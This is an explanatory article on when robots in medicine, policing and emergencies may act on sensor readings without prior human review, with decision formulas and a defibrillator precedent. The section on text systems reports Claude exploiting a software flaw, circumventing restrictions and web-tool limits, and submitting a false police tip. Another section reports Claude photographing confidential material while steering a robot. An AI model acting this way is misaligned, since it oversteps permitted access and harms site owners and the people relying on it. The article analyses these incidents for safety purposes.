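# Safety of robots that act on sensor readings without prior human review in medicine, policing and emergencies

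## How a robot differs from a text system whose output is read first

Embodied AI is artificial intelligence that senses its surroundings and acts on them through a physical machine. In *Embodied AI*, a survey of the risks and the policies that address them, Perlo, Robey and colleagues (2025) note that such robots already deliver packages, patrol public spaces as security guards and help look after people in elder-care homes. They concede that the label is partly marketing, meant to set recent machines apart from older robots, but there is a real difference. A classic factory robot repeats a programmed path, usually behind a fence, while the newer machines move according to what their sensors detect, in rooms not designed for them. In medicine, policing and emergency response, they often move towards a person, and may do so before anyone has checked the sensor reading.

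If a language model on a hospital ward writes "give the injection", a nurse reads the instruction and looks at the patient before acting. The nurse may notice an allergy band, or a chart showing that a colleague gave the same dose an hour ago. If a robot reaches the same conclusion from its own sensor readings and gives the injection itself, the mistake may be identical, but nobody checks the decision before the needle goes in.

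### From sensor to movement

Most robots work in a loop. Sensors take a measurement, and software turns it into a state estimate, which is the robot's internal account of where things are and what condition they are in. A decision step picks an action, motors carry it out, and the sensors measure again because the movement has changed the scene. In a robot that inserts a needle into a vein, the software uses an image to estimate that the vein lies a few millimetres under the skin. The decision step sets an angle and a depth, and the motor advances the needle slightly before the next image arrives. A wrong estimate of the vein's position makes the needle miss, even if every later step works perfectly. The same software processes the next image, so the loop may not correct the error or signal a fault.

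In a modular design, separate programs handle perception, planning and control, and each passes its result to the next. An engineer can print out the state estimate and compare it with the patient's arm. *Embodied AI in Action* (Li, Schmitt and colleagues, 2026), a white paper from a panel at the SAE World Congress, describes an industry moving from this design to end-to-end systems, in which one model does all three tasks. These systems use computing power more efficiently, but they are harder to interpret and so need more testing after development.

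The best-known design of this type is the vision-language-action model, a neural network that turns camera images and instructions into motor commands. *The Case for Physical AI Safety*, a white paper from a new nonprofit called the Physical AI Safety Institute, describes one popular way to build one. Developers start with a model that already handles images and text. They reassign its least-used tokens (the small units in which it reads and writes) as "action tokens", which stand for movements. Then they train the model on recordings of people steering a robot by remote control, each paired with the camera images and a written task, until it produces the tokens that reproduce those movements. The model generates action tokens the same way it generates text. Some designs depart further from the language model, such as π0.5, a recent general-purpose robot model in which a separate component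 generates movements in short sequences.

The shortened loop omits the written state estimate. The network must still represent the vein somehow to aim at it, but it doesn't output the vein's position. Some of this information can be recovered. The Physical AI Safety Institute's founders have looked inside such models and found that concepts from the original language training survive the training on movement and affect the robot's behaviour. They say it is still poorly understood how those concepts combine with the new action vocabulary. For now, a hospital that wants to check what a robot has perceived before it moves has an obvious place to do so in a modular system but not in an end-to-end one.

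### The ladder of human involvement

People can enter the loop at different points. Five arrangements cover most cases, in descending order of human control.

| Arrangement | The person's part | With an injection |
|---|---|---|
| Teleoperation | Controls the robot's movements from a distance | A nurse steers the needle from a console |
| Prior review | Checks a proposed action and approves it before it takes effect | The needle stays put until a nurse presses "approve" |
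| Veto window | Can cancel, within a short period, an action that will otherwise go ahead | The needle goes in after ten seconds unless a nurse presses "cancel" |
| Supervision | Watches a machine that acts on its own, and can interrupt it | The needle goes in at once, and a nurse at the bedside can stop it |
| Inspection only afterwards | Reads the record once the action is over | A nurse goes through the day's injections in the evening |

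If the nurse is called away, a robot that needs prior review does not give the patient the injection, but a robot with a veto window gives it without anyone having checked. The two arrangements look alike on a screen, and vendors may describe both as human approval.

A short veto window can also encourage overtrust, which means relying on a machine more than its record warrants. ICRAC's *Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems*, from a committee of academics who campaign for limits on robot weapons, calls such a window "unacceptable" for this reason and because it leaves no room for doubt. The guidelines also call it "unacceptable" for a computer to pick the target and a person merely to approve it. They cite an experiment by the engineer Mary Cummings with an interface for directing Tomahawk missiles in flight, where operators who worked this way became significantly less accurate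 when the computer's recommendation was wrong. ICRAC is an advocacy group, and directing missiles is very different from giving injections, but people outside the military also accept ready-made answers. A nurse who approves two hundred correct injections in a row may well stop checking the patient's arm before approving the next one.

In 1978 Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank proposed a ten-level scale of automation, at a time when systems were commonly seen as either automated or not. At the middle levels of their scale, a computer acts if a person approves, acts unless the person vetoes it within a limited time, or acts and then reports. In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) added a second dimension by separating four functions, which are acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it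 out. They argued that designers can automate each function to a low or a high degree. A device that finds the vein but leaves the needle to the nurse automates analysis to a high degree and execution to a low one. Because a robot has no single level of autonomy, a buyer does better to ask how autonomous it is in each function and for each kind of action. Parasuraman and colleagues also pointed out that automation changes human work instead of simply replacing it. For example, a nurse who supervises a needle robot no longer practises injections and has to spot the robot's rare errors.

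### What a body changes

The most obvious difference is how much time a person has to review the output. A nurse can spend a minute checking a sentence, but a robot in contact with a moving body has to correct its course many times a second, too fast for anyone to approve each correction. Alt, Burns-Mill and Nelson, who are setting up a research lab for the safety of physical AI, expect that some part of the AI in any robot will have to run in such fast closed loops, and that monitoring methods must become much more efficient to keep up. A person therefore has to approve something larger than a motor command, such as the whole puncture, and the robot then works under supervision at best until the puncture is finished. A manufacturer's statement that a clinician approves every action is hard to assess without knowing how long an action lasts and how much the machine may change it after the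 approval.

Barez (2026) argues in *AI robots can go rogue* that poor judgement in a text interface produces a typo or an invented fact, whereas in the physical world the result may be irreversible. This understates the harm text can do, since a wrong dose in a note does just as much damage if a tired nurse follows it. The note gives someone time to catch the mistake, but that safeguard depends on how carefully the person reads it. The Physical AI Safety Institute cites a case now in litigation in which Google's Gemini model allegedly sent a man to a storage unit at Miami International Airport with instructions to stage a "catastrophic accident" involving a truck. The institute uses the case to argue that an AI system without a body needs a human to act for it, and that a robot would not. That is true, but on this account the man went home because he got tired of waiting for a truck that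 never came, and not because he had reviewed the instruction and rejected it.

Safety also depends on the scene. Barez gives the example of pouring boiling water from a kettle, which takes the same tilt, flow and path through the air whether the water lands in a mug or on a child's hand, so nothing in the movement itself marks it as harmful. He contrasts this with chatbots, whose safety he calls absolute, since a model should not give out a bomb recipe no matter who asks. That is true of bomb recipes but less true of "give the injection", which is good advice for one patient and dangerous for the next. The difference seems to be who supplies the missing context. A nurse who reads the advice can look at the patient before acting, while a robot has to rely on its own sensors, and if their readings lead it to mistake a hand for a mug, nobody checks before it pours. Alt and colleagues also point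 to findings that models which can identify a risk in the abstract still fail to act safely in a concrete scene.

The kettle example also shows why motor commands are hard to check. Any competent reader can understand a sentence and object to it, but a motor command is a set of numbers for joints and grippers. To judge it, a reviewer needs to know what is in the arm's path, and an automatic checker needs that information in machine-readable form. Alt and colleagues observe that producing such a description again requires AI systems to perceive and interpret the scene, and those systems may themselves be unsafe. A checker that relies on the robot's own cameras and software can approve the pour onto the hand for the same reason that the robot proposed it.

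Safeguards that developers built for text do not reliably carry over to robots. The Physical AI Safety Institute describes a demonstration by Sharrock and colleagues in which Claude, a language model from the company Anthropic, was steering a robot and photographed confidential material with the robot's camera when a user asked. The same model refuses to give out a user's secrets in text. The demonstration shows that a model's good record in conversation is weak evidence of how it will behave when controlling a robot, though a single demonstration does not establish how common such gaps are.

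Finally, robots are difficult to recall. A developer that hosts a language model on its own servers can withdraw it from every user at once. Robot makers may put the computing on the robot itself because network connections lag and drop out. Shutting down or reconfiguring a fleet may then require sending people to warehouses, hospitals and private homes, which limits how fast anyone can respond to a newly discovered fault. A permanent network link would solve that but, as Alt and colleagues note, it would also give attackers an entry point and create a standing privacy problem. A remote stop can also cause harm, for example if it halts a robot while its needle is in a patient's arm.

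### How far robots in care already act on their own

The best count of how much authority robots have to act in practice, compared with other health technology, comes from Ragusa, Guiducci and Cavallo (2027), in *From AI-Enabled Remote Patient Monitoring Toward Agentic Robotics*, a review accepted for the 2027 volume of the *Annual Review of Control, Robotics, and Autonomous Systems*. They searched three databases for papers from 2018 onwards on remote patient monitoring and assisted living, and kept 93 that described a specific system. Sixteen of those systems had a robot body. Two reviewers independently screened the papers, and the team placed each system on a four-step scale of how closely its decisions connect to actions.

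| Level | Meaning | Embodied (16) | Others (77) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A0 | Senses, predicts or passes on data, without decision support | 1 | 3 |
| A1 | Analyses, alerts or recommends; people keep authority over care | 6 | 61 |
| A2 | Proposes, prepares, coordinates or triggers an action that needs human authorisation or supervision | 6 | 8 |
| A3 | Carries out a care action without immediate human confirmation, within set rules | 3 | 5 |

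Nine of the 16 embodied systems (56%) reached A2 or A3, compared with 13 of the 77 others (17%). The odds of reaching these levels were 6.33 times as high for embodied systems (the odds ratio). A gap that large would rarely arise by chance (p = 0.002).

The headline figure combines robots that wait for a nurse's review with robots that a nurse only supervises, because A2 covers both. Only A3 clearly means action without prior review, and its counts are 3 of 16 and 5 of 77. The same statistical test on those counts alone gives a p-value of about 0.14, so the difference could easily be due to chance. The review supports the claim that robots in this field are closer to action, but it does not settle whether they more often act without prior review.

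Ragusa and colleagues also graded how close each system was to real use, from a design on paper (M0) through laboratory prototypes (M1) and pilots with real users (M2) to sustained deployment (M3). Only four systems had reached sustained deployment, all at A1 and none with a body. Three robots combined A2 with a pilot: a social robot that presented patient data on hospital rounds, a telepresence robot that drove itself short distances under human command, and a humanoid that helped children to manage diabetes. So all three robots at A3 were still designs or laboratory prototypes. Two of the eight A3 systems, counting those with and without bodies, had no identifiable governance mechanism. The companion robot ElliQ has reached customers, but its makers limit it to reminders, conversation and wellness, and do not intend it to diagnose or treat.

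These numbers have important limits. Sixteen is a small group. The search excluded surgical robots, which are among the most consequential medical robots. A robot prototype counted only if it belonged to a larger system linking sensing to monitoring, decisions or action, and that rule may itself have favoured robots that act. The review did not examine clinical effectiveness. The review also stresses that the association is not causal. Putting a monitoring program into a robot does not give it authority to act, and a program without a body can have a lot of authority. For a hospital considering an unsupervised care robot, the deployment figures are probably more useful, and this literature contains no record of routine use for the hospital to consult.

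### Text systems that act without review

Language models now browse the web, run programs and fill in forms, often with nobody reading along, so having a nurse read the output first is a passing stage of the technology. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) provides good evidence of this. It describes four kinds of behaviour by Claude on real systems: exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitting a sensitive form it should not have submitted, working around a restriction to reach data behind a token or a fee, and using link-shortening services to get past limits on its web tool. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal.

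Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, was assigned to invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages. On 18 July it came to PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, where the Philadelphia police collect information on open homicide cases, and filled in the form to indicate that it might have information about one of the killings. The police learned of this 81 days later, on 7 October, when Anthropic told them. They then found the submission in the site's records, marked as spam and never forwarded to them.

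The false tip belongs on the bottom rung of the ladder, below a robot that waits for a nurse's approval, so any rule that treats text as safe and robots as dangerous would rank the two wrongly. Little came of the tip because the form only entered a queue. Before an officer could knock on anyone's door, one person would have had to pass the tip on and another would have had to believe it, and a clerk could delete the record at any point. A robot arm already moving towards a patient has no such queue in front of it. The software was also easier to stop. Southern (2026), in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, reports that the company cut live web access for its internal evaluations, which did not require visiting anyone's home.

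Software failures will not always have such mild consequences. Anthropic rated these cases as significantly less severe than cybersecurity incidents it had disclosed in July and September, and if a program publishes a patient's records, the disclosure cannot be undone. Some robot actions are easy to reverse, such as rolling a few metres down an empty corridor. It is therefore more useful to distinguish between actions than between kinds of machine, based on whether an action takes effect before anyone reviews it and whether anyone can undo it. Robots usually do worse on both counts, because motors act faster than people can check and injured tissue does not go back to how it was. These criteria do not settle whether a given action should wait for a person, because waiting can also injure people.

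## Deciding which actions may go ahead without prior review

Whether a robot should wait for human review depends on the action, and one robot performs many. A ward robot may carry linen, open doors, put a slipped oxygen mask back on a patient and give injections. The harm from a mistake can range from a minute's delay with linen to a patient's death with an injection. The first step is therefore to list the robot's actions and decide whether each one may go ahead without review, instead of approving or rejecting the robot as a whole.

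Each entry in the list of actions a robot may take without prior review should name the action, the people it may affect and the conditions that must hold before it starts. "Gives injections" is too broad, because it covers both a vitamin for an alert adult and a sedative for a confused one. The entry should also record the harm that could result if the robot acts when it should not, fails to act when it should, or waits for a person. An end-to-end model does not come with such a list and can produce any movement the motors allow, so the manufacturer has to show what restricts the robot to the listed actions.

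The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, already approves one machine in roughly this way. An automated external defibrillator is a portable device, common in airports and schools, that gives an electric shock to a heart that has stopped pumping blood. The FDA's *Summary of Safety and Effectiveness Data* (2018) for the Powerheart range covers a single treatment, for people who are unresponsive, not breathing normally and without a pulse. Even an entry this narrow can leave something out. *Automated external defibrillator*, a 2025 study of cardiac arrest in children, notes that there are no separate rules for how accurately the device must read a child's heart rhythm, so the study applied the adult rules.

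### When acting beats doing nothing

Suppose a robot's sensors indicate that a patient's oxygen mask has slipped. Let p be the probability that the action is needed, A the loss if the robot acts wrongly, and B the loss if it wrongly does nothing. If the robot acts, it is wrong with probability 1 − p, so the expected loss is (1 − p)A. If it does nothing, the expected loss is pB. Acting is better when (1 − p)A is smaller than pB, which rearranges to:

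**p > A/(A + B)**

The probability at which the robot should act depends only on the ratio between the loss from acting wrongly and the loss from failing to act, so nobody has to assign an injury a monetary value. If both mistakes are equally bad, the robot should act when the action is more likely than not to be needed. If failing to act is ten times worse, a probability just over 9% is enough. If acting wrongly is nine times worse, the probability must exceed 90%.

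Doctors have used this reasoning for decades. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (Pauker and Kassirer, 1980) derived thresholds for when to withhold a treatment, when to run a test first and when to treat at once. *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) applied similar reasoning to software with LookOut, a scheduling assistant that could act, do nothing or ask the user.

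The hard part is finding p, the share of cases in which the action is needed among all those where the robot concludes that it is. This share depends on the base rate, so it differs from the robot's overall accuracy, and a model's own confidence score may be badly off. *Performance Aspects of Automated Rhythm Detection Capabilities for AEDs* (Krauthamer, Gomatam and Tovar, 2010) gives the example of a defibrillator that detects 90% of the rhythms that need a shock and correctly leaves alone 99% of the rest. In one hospital study, 23% of adults and 14% of children with apparent cardiac arrest had a rhythm that needed a shock. When the device advised a shock, it would be right for 96.4% of the adults but 93.6% of the children, even though it detects rhythms equally well in both groups. When the condition a robot looks for is much rarer, as it often is in police work, p can be much lower.

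### When review is worth the delay

An action that passes this test is better than doing nothing, but having a person check it first might be better still. Let r be the share of wrong actions that the reviewer stops, q the share of right actions that the reviewer blocks by mistake, and D the loss from the delay when the action was needed. Review then prevents an expected loss of (1 − p)rA. It costs pqB in blocked actions and pD in delay, so it pays when:

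**(1 − p)rA > pqB + pD**

The formula leaves out the reviewer's time. It also counts the delay for needed actions that the reviewer then blocks, which slightly overstates the downside of review.

Two hypothetical cases show how the harm from acting wrongly can compare with the harm from failing to act. In the first, a robot puts a slipped oxygen mask back on a patient. Doing this by mistake annoys a patient who had taken the mask off to drink, while failing to do it when needed leaves a patient short of oxygen. In the second, a robot gives a clot-dissolving drug to patients who seem to be having a stroke. The drug can cause serious bleeding in a patient who does not need it, but withholding it can leave a patient who does need it disabled.

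| | Oxygen mask | Clot-dissolving drug |
|---|---|---|
| Probability that the action is needed (p) | 0.95 | 0.6 |
| Loss from acting wrongly (A) | 1 | 100 |
| Loss from wrongly not acting (B) | 10 | 100 |
| Loss from delay (D) | 1 | 10 |
| Wrong actions stopped (r) | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Right actions blocked (q) | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Threshold for acting, A/(A + B) | 0.09 | 0.5 |
| Loss that review prevents, (1 − p)rA | 0.04 | 32 |
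| Loss that review causes, pqB + pD | 1.425 | 9 |

Both actions pass the first test. For the mask, review causes about 36 times as much loss as it prevents. Even a perfect reviewer, who stopped every wrong action and blocked no right ones, would prevent a loss of 0.05 but cause a loss of 0.95 through delay. For the drug, review clearly prevents more loss than it causes, and would do so until the loss from delay rose from 10 to about 48.

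Solving the formula for p with the same figures shows that review of the drug is no longer worthwhile once the robot is about 84% certain. Below about 19%, it is better to leave the patient alone than to send the proposal to a reviewer who lets a fifth of wrong injections through. Between these two thresholds, a person should decide. Pauker and Kassirer describe the same pattern, with a diagnostic test in place of the reviewer.

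Many doctors would be alarmed by a robot that gives such a drug on its own at 84%. They probably think a needless bleed is worse than an untreated stroke, in which case A should be higher than B. People have to choose these values themselves and state them before doing the calculation. Since every input is an estimate, it makes sense to repeat the calculation with the highest and lowest plausible figures. If the answer changes within that range, the calculation does not justify acting without review.

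### The defibrillator as a precedent

A defibrillator acts physically on someone's body in response to a sensor reading, often with nobody present who could check the reading. It has been in clinical use since the early 1980s. It is not a robot, since it does not move and a person has to carry it to the patient and attach it.

Two adhesive pads on the chest pick up the heart's electrical signal, and software classifies the rhythm. The main rhythms that call for a shock are ventricular fibrillation, in which the heart muscle quivers without pumping, and rapid ventricular tachycardia, in which it beats too fast to pump properly. Neither a normal rhythm nor a flat line calls for a shock. Didon, Jekova and colleagues (2024) studied one defibrillator with the Paris Fire Brigade in *Clinical performance of AED shock advisory system*. The device's standard analysis takes five seconds, and rescuers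 pause chest compressions for it because compressions distort the signal.

According to the FDA's *Automated External Defibrillators (AEDs)*, a semi-automated defibrillator prompts the user to press a button to deliver the shock, while a fully automated one delivers it without user intervention. St John, the New Zealand ambulance service, explains that the machine decides whether to shock in both cases, and that the button gives people time to stand back. The button formally provides prior review, and bystanders can check that nobody is touching the patient before they press it. But most bystanders cannot read a heart rhythm, so they have little chance of noticing a wrong diagnosis, and r is close to zero for that kind of error.

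However, q is not zero. *Automated external defibrillator and operator performance in out-of-hospital cardiac arrest* (Zijlstra, Bekkers and colleagues, 2017) examined 1,091 occasions on which a defibrillator advised a shock. The advice was wrong in 4% of them, more often because of the operator than the device. In 5%, no shock followed, mostly because the operator failed to deliver it, removed the device or switched it off. These figures are close to those of the oxygen mask. The paper concluded that fully automatic models might prevent most of the errors. An earlier study in Boston, *Performance and error analysis of automated external defibrillator use* (2001), found 132 errors in 3,448 rhythm readings. Two led to a wrongful shock, and in the other 130 a patient who needed a shock did not get one. Operators accounted for more than half of all the errors.

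Removing the shock button from a defibrillator does not necessarily help, though. Beckers, Fries and colleagues (2005), in *Minimal instructions improve the performance of laypersons*, had 236 new medical students use a training defibrillator on a dummy. Without instruction, students with the semi-automatic version averaged 77.5 seconds to deliver a shock, and those with the automatic version averaged 85.2. The automatic version's built-in delay of about three seconds explains only part of the gap. A week later, after a short lecture, three students with the automatic version failed to deliver a shock because they turned it off while looking for a shock button. A robot that takes over a step people expect to perform can cause similar confusion.

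The American Heart Association set accuracy goals for automated external defibrillators in 1997. *Cascade Skip-Connection BiLSTM Autoencoder for CPR Artifact Removal*, a 2026 paper on cleaning up the heart signal, lists them. A device must detect more than 90% of cases of coarse (clearly visible) ventricular fibrillation and more than 75% of cases of rapid ventricular tachycardia (its sensitivity). It must also withhold the shock in more than 99% of normal rhythms and more than 95% of other rhythms that do not call for one (its specificity).

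The goals are stricter for wrongful shocks than for misses, although the FDA's Powerheart summary ranks a missed rhythm as the most serious possible harm and a wrongful shock to a heart that is still pumping as the seventh. Part of the explanation may be that a defibrillator repeats its analysis about every two minutes, so it can correct a miss after a delay, but nobody can undo a shock. Krauthamer and colleagues explain the differences between the goals by the risk and benefit of shocking each rhythm, and a patient with a normal heartbeat gains nothing from a shock. The precedent therefore supports setting a separate accuracy requirement for each situation, since a single overall figure would hide these differences.

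The harm from delaying a defibrillator shock is unusually well measured. *Association Between Delay to First Shock and Successful First-Shock Ventricular Fibrillation Termination* (Stieglis, Verkaik and colleagues, 2024) followed 3,723 patients in the Netherlands whose collapse someone had witnessed. Each extra minute between the emergency call and the first shock was associated with a 6% lower probability of leaving hospital alive, in relative terms, so a 50% chance would fall to 47%. The study was observational, and slow responses may differ in other ways, although the researchers adjusted for several of them. At that rate, the harm from human review depends heavily on how long it takes. A remote cardiologist who took two minutes to confirm a shock would cut the patient's chance of survival by about 12%, while a bystander who took five seconds to press a button would cut it by about 0.5%.

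The review can be automated. The Paris device can also read the rhythm during compressions, when the signal is poor. If it detects a rhythm that needs a shock, it prompts the rescuers to stop compressions and takes a second reading of the clean signal. Didon and colleagues report that the first reading wrongly indicated a shock 117 times, and that the second corrected 114 of those errors but also rejected 6 of 380 correct readings. In the formula, r is 97% and q is 1.6%, and the pause lasts about ten seconds. The manufacturer employs some of the paper's authors. The second reading uses a better signal than the first, so a robot that checks the same blurred image twice would not get the same benefit.

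A newer defibrillator is closer to a robot, because nobody has to decide that the patient has collapsed. The FDA's *Summary of Safety and Effectiveness Data (SSED)* (2025) describes the Jewel, which at-risk patients wear on the chest around the clock. A machine-learning model monitors the heart rhythm and sounds an alarm when it detects a dangerous one. After further analysis the device waits eight seconds, then delivers a shock unless the patient has pressed a button to defer it. This short veto window has an advantage that most lack, because a patient who can press the button is probably not in ventricular fibrillation, which soon causes loss of consciousness.

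Defibrillators are a limited precedent because they choose between two actions based on one well-understood signal, while a ward robot has to interpret a whole room. Their safety record is also imperfect. ECRI's *FDA Requires Premarket Approval for Automated External Defibrillators* (2016) reports that the FDA received about 72,000 adverse event reports between January 2005 and September 2014, and that manufacturers began more than 100 recalls. In response, the agency imposed a stricter approval process.

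### Whether human reviewers improve decisions

Both invented cases assume a reviewer who stops 80% of wrong actions and blocks only 5% of right ones. Real reviewers may do much worse. The broadest evidence comes from *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), which pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people and an AI system did separately and together. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output.

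On average, people and AI together did better than people alone but worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The shortfall against the better of the two was small (a standardised difference of −0.23, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.39 to −0.07). The combination did better than either alone when people were better than the AI (+0.46), but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (−0.54).

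In one set of experiments in the review, an AI spotted fake hotel reviews with 73% accuracy and people with 55%. Together they reached 69%, four points below the AI alone. When the task was to classify pictures of birds, the AI was again right 73% of the time, but people scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the machine. On average, having the AI explain its answer or state its confidence made no significant difference, although vendors often present such features as safeguards.

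Review of robots may still be useful despite these results. Such experiments typically count every error equally, but a reviewer who makes more errors overall may still prevent the worst ones. The experiments also varied enormously, and most asked people to choose among fixed options, not to stop a machine. Today's AI systems are much stronger than those of 2023, so cases where the AI does better alone are probably more common now. However, a nurse at the bedside has information that the robot's camera misses, and so can add much more than a reviewer who sees only the robot's video.

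Short experiments also don't capture how months of routine approvals affect a reviewer. Habit reduces both r, the share of wrong proposals the reviewer blocks, and q, the share of correct ones. If the reviewer ends up approving everything, review adds delay and has no benefit. With the clot-dissolving drug, a reviewer who never blocks a needed injection still has to stop at least 15% of the wrong ones to make up for the delay. This is harder with a more accurate robot. If one proposal in a thousand is wrong, a reviewer may go weeks without seeing an error, and nobody can tell from a log full of approvals whether the reviewer was careful. A hospital can measure r directly by slipping simulated wrong proposals into the queue, with the robot unable to carry them out, and counting how many the reviewer stops.

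### Losses that should not go into a sum

Some people will object to adding up expected losses at all, because the method allows enough benefits elsewhere to outweigh a wrongful injury. If a police robot injures an innocent person, saying that the same policy prevented more injuries to others does not seem an adequate answer. The state has a duty not to injure that person, and someone should be held accountable for the decision.

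The objection is weaker for defibrillators, because the same patient bears the loss from a wrongful shock and the loss from a missed one. Someone whose heart may have stopped has good reason to accept a small risk of a wrongful shock in return for a better chance of survival. When a police robot uses force, one person may bear the loss from a mistake while others gain the protection, and most people who bear that loss never agreed to the exchange. Adding up the losses without considering who bears them ignores this difference.

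The usual reply is that such actions can be excluded beforehand. A city can rule that no robot may use force against a person on its own reading, however high p is, and apply the formulas only to the remaining actions. Keeping one formula and making A infinite for wrongful injury would prohibit almost everything, because even a robot rolling down a corridor has a tiny chance of hurting someone, and an infinite loss multiplied by a tiny probability is still infinite. The exclusion therefore has to cover specific kinds of action, such as aiming force at a person, rather than every action that could end in an injury.

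Banning an action does not eliminate B. In some emergencies, a robot that waits for an officer's decision will act too late, and people who support the ban should admit that they accept those losses. The boundary of the ban also needs care, because an action that uses no force, such as blocking a doorway, can still trap someone in a fire. Requiring an officer's approval answers the objection only if the officer actually makes the decision instead of approving out of habit.

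## Why a robot and a person perceive the same scene differently

Whether a robot should be allowed to act without review depends largely on how often it reads the scene correctly. A person in the same place may read the scene differently, and either may be wrong. Suppose a man is lying in a smoky corridor of a burning apartment building, holding an asthma inhaler, a short L-shaped plastic tube. A search robot approaches from one end and a firefighter from the other. The robot reports an unconscious person who may be holding a pistol. The firefighter sees smoke and a dark shape that she takes for a rolled-up carpet.

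### What each sensor measures

Ordinary cameras and human eyes both rely on visible light, which smoke scatters, so they lose sight of a person in smoke at roughly the same distance. A thermal camera measures the infrared radiation that surfaces give off and can often show a warm body through smoke. If it shows a warm shape where a firefighter sees nothing, both observations can be accurate, because the camera detects infrared radiation and the eye detects visible light. Lidar measures distance by timing pulses of laser light, while radar uses radio waves and ultrasound sensors use sound.

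Smoke affects lidar much more than radar. *AF-RLIO* (2025), a paper on robot positioning, describes a wheeled robot driving through dense artificial smoke outdoors. A positioning program that relied on lidar failed immediately and was off by 12.8 metres, while three programs that used radar were off by 0.55 to 0.67 metres. In *LiDAR Teach, Radar Repeat* (2026), chemical smoke severely degraded lidar but left radar unaffected. *Resilient Decentralized Radar-LiDAR-Inertial Odometry in Challenging Subterranean Environments* (2026) reports that lidar positioning in a tunnel got steadily worse as theatrical fog thickened. None of these tests exposed the sensors to the heat of a real fire. Radar also gives a much coarser picture. It can detect something the size of a man on the floor, but not an inhaler in his hand.

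A thermal image may not show the inhaler either, because the man's hand has warmed it. *ThermEval* (Shrivastava, 2026) tested 25 vision-language models, which take in pictures and text and answer in text, on about 55,000 questions about thermal images. The models consistently failed at reasoning about temperature, and did worse when the images used different colours for the same temperatures. *TaFall* (2026) describes a thermal fall detector that mistook the warm part of a bed for a person after the real person had left the picture.

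The firefighter can miss things too. She cannot see or smell carbon monoxide, which may be why the man collapsed, but a gas sensor on the robot could detect it. However, she may hear him wheeze and can feel for a pulse, which a robot without a microphone or touch sensors cannot do.

### Viewpoint and hidden objects

The robot's camera is close to the floor at one end of the corridor, and the man's body hides his hand from it. The firefighter is at the other end and could see the hand if the smoke cleared. Liu and Yang (2026), in *Active Perception for Embodied Disambiguation*, distinguish two kinds of missing information. A robot can get the first kind, which is in the scene but not in its current view, by moving its camera. The second kind exists only in someone's mind, such as which of two medicines a patient wants, so the robot has to ask.

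In one experiment, a robot arm was tested on nine tabletop scenarios. In five of them, the first view hid or blurred the detail the robot needed. The robot chose the right object in two of those five when it relied on the first view, and in all five when it moved its camera before choosing. Asking the user also worked in all five, but an unconscious man cannot answer, so a robot that finds one in a corridor has to move its camera.

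Perspective causes errors even when nothing is hidden. The robot may need to judge whether it can pass between the man and the wall. *CueClash* (Dan, 2026) tested such judgements on computer-generated scenes of simple blocks. In one image, a cube near the camera was 132 pixels wide and a gap further away was 60, so the cube looked too wide to fit. The cube would have fit, because its actual width was 1.12 units and the gap's was 1.85. Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.6 Flash all answered that it would not.

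Across five kinds of spatial judgement at medium difficulty, GPT-5.5 was right 96% of the time when the flat picture suggested the correct answer and 61% when the picture was misleading. When given the objects' ground coordinates and a definition of each relation, the three models were right 99 to 100% of the time, so they could reason about the layout but had trouble extracting it from the picture. Dan ran these tests at low reasoning effort. When Opus 5.5 drew maps of the scenes from above, it corrected about 60% of the perspective distortion in depth. Earlier studies found that people looking at real scenes correct a similar share.

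### Old, noisy and misaligned readings

A state estimate describes the moment the sensors took their measurements. If the robot mapped the corridor two minutes ago, its map may show clear floor where the man has since collapsed. The firefighter has the same problem if a neighbour told her five minutes ago that everyone was out. Even a short delay matters at speed. *Silent Failures in Physical AI* (Or, 2026) gives the example of a warehouse robot moving at 1.2 metres per second with a delay of a quarter of a second. The robot travels 30 centimetres before it starts to brake, and needs 95 centimetres to stop, including a small safety margin. If a pallet blocks its view and it can rely on only 80 centimetres of clear floor, it should not go ahead.

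Some sensors also stop measuring for short periods. The thermal camera used in *Asking a Multimodal LLM Whether Someone Fell* (Junca and Junca, 2026) paused roughly 28 times an hour to correct itself, each time for about 1.8 seconds, which is long enough for a person to fall.

Fire adds noise to sensor readings. *VULCAN* (2026), which describes a team of robots for indoor fires, lists flickering flames, drifting smoke and false signals in the thermal sensor as sources. The robots' software reduces this noise by removing isolated points from their map. Any such filter could also remove a person's hand if the sensors picked it up as only a few isolated points.

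Calibration records how the robot's sensors line up with each other. If a knock turns the thermal camera by two degrees, a warm spot ten metres away will appear about 35 centimetres from its true position. The robot may then assign the man's body heat to the wall beside him and classify the shape on the floor as an object. A fogged mask also degrades the firefighter's view, but she can usually tell that it is fogged. Someone can also deceive a robot's sensors, as *Safety in Embodied AI* (Li, Zheng et al., 2026) documents at length.

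### Recognition in unfamiliar conditions

A robot can mislabel a scene even when its sensors measure it well. Developers typically train vision-language models on clean, well-lit images, as *HorusEye* (2026) points out, and a smoky corridor looks very different. This difference between the conditions in training and those in use is called distribution shift.

Junca and Junca of Senecta, which is developing a home monitor, tested fall detection in an occupied home. Two conventional detectors trained on staged falls in a laboratory caught nearly every new fall in the laboratory, but they raised 14.2 and 23.9 false alarms a day in the home. Gemini 3.8 Flash, a general model with no special training for the task, raised none in 76 hours of ordinary life in the same home, but it recognised only four of the nine staged falls that the camera could see.

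Many of the misses came from one sentence in the model's instructions, which said that a person who goes out of view has not fallen. Without that sentence, the model detected all nine falls, but it also reported a fall when someone lay down on purpose. How a robot interprets the man in the corridor may therefore depend on an instruction that neither he nor the firefighter has seen.

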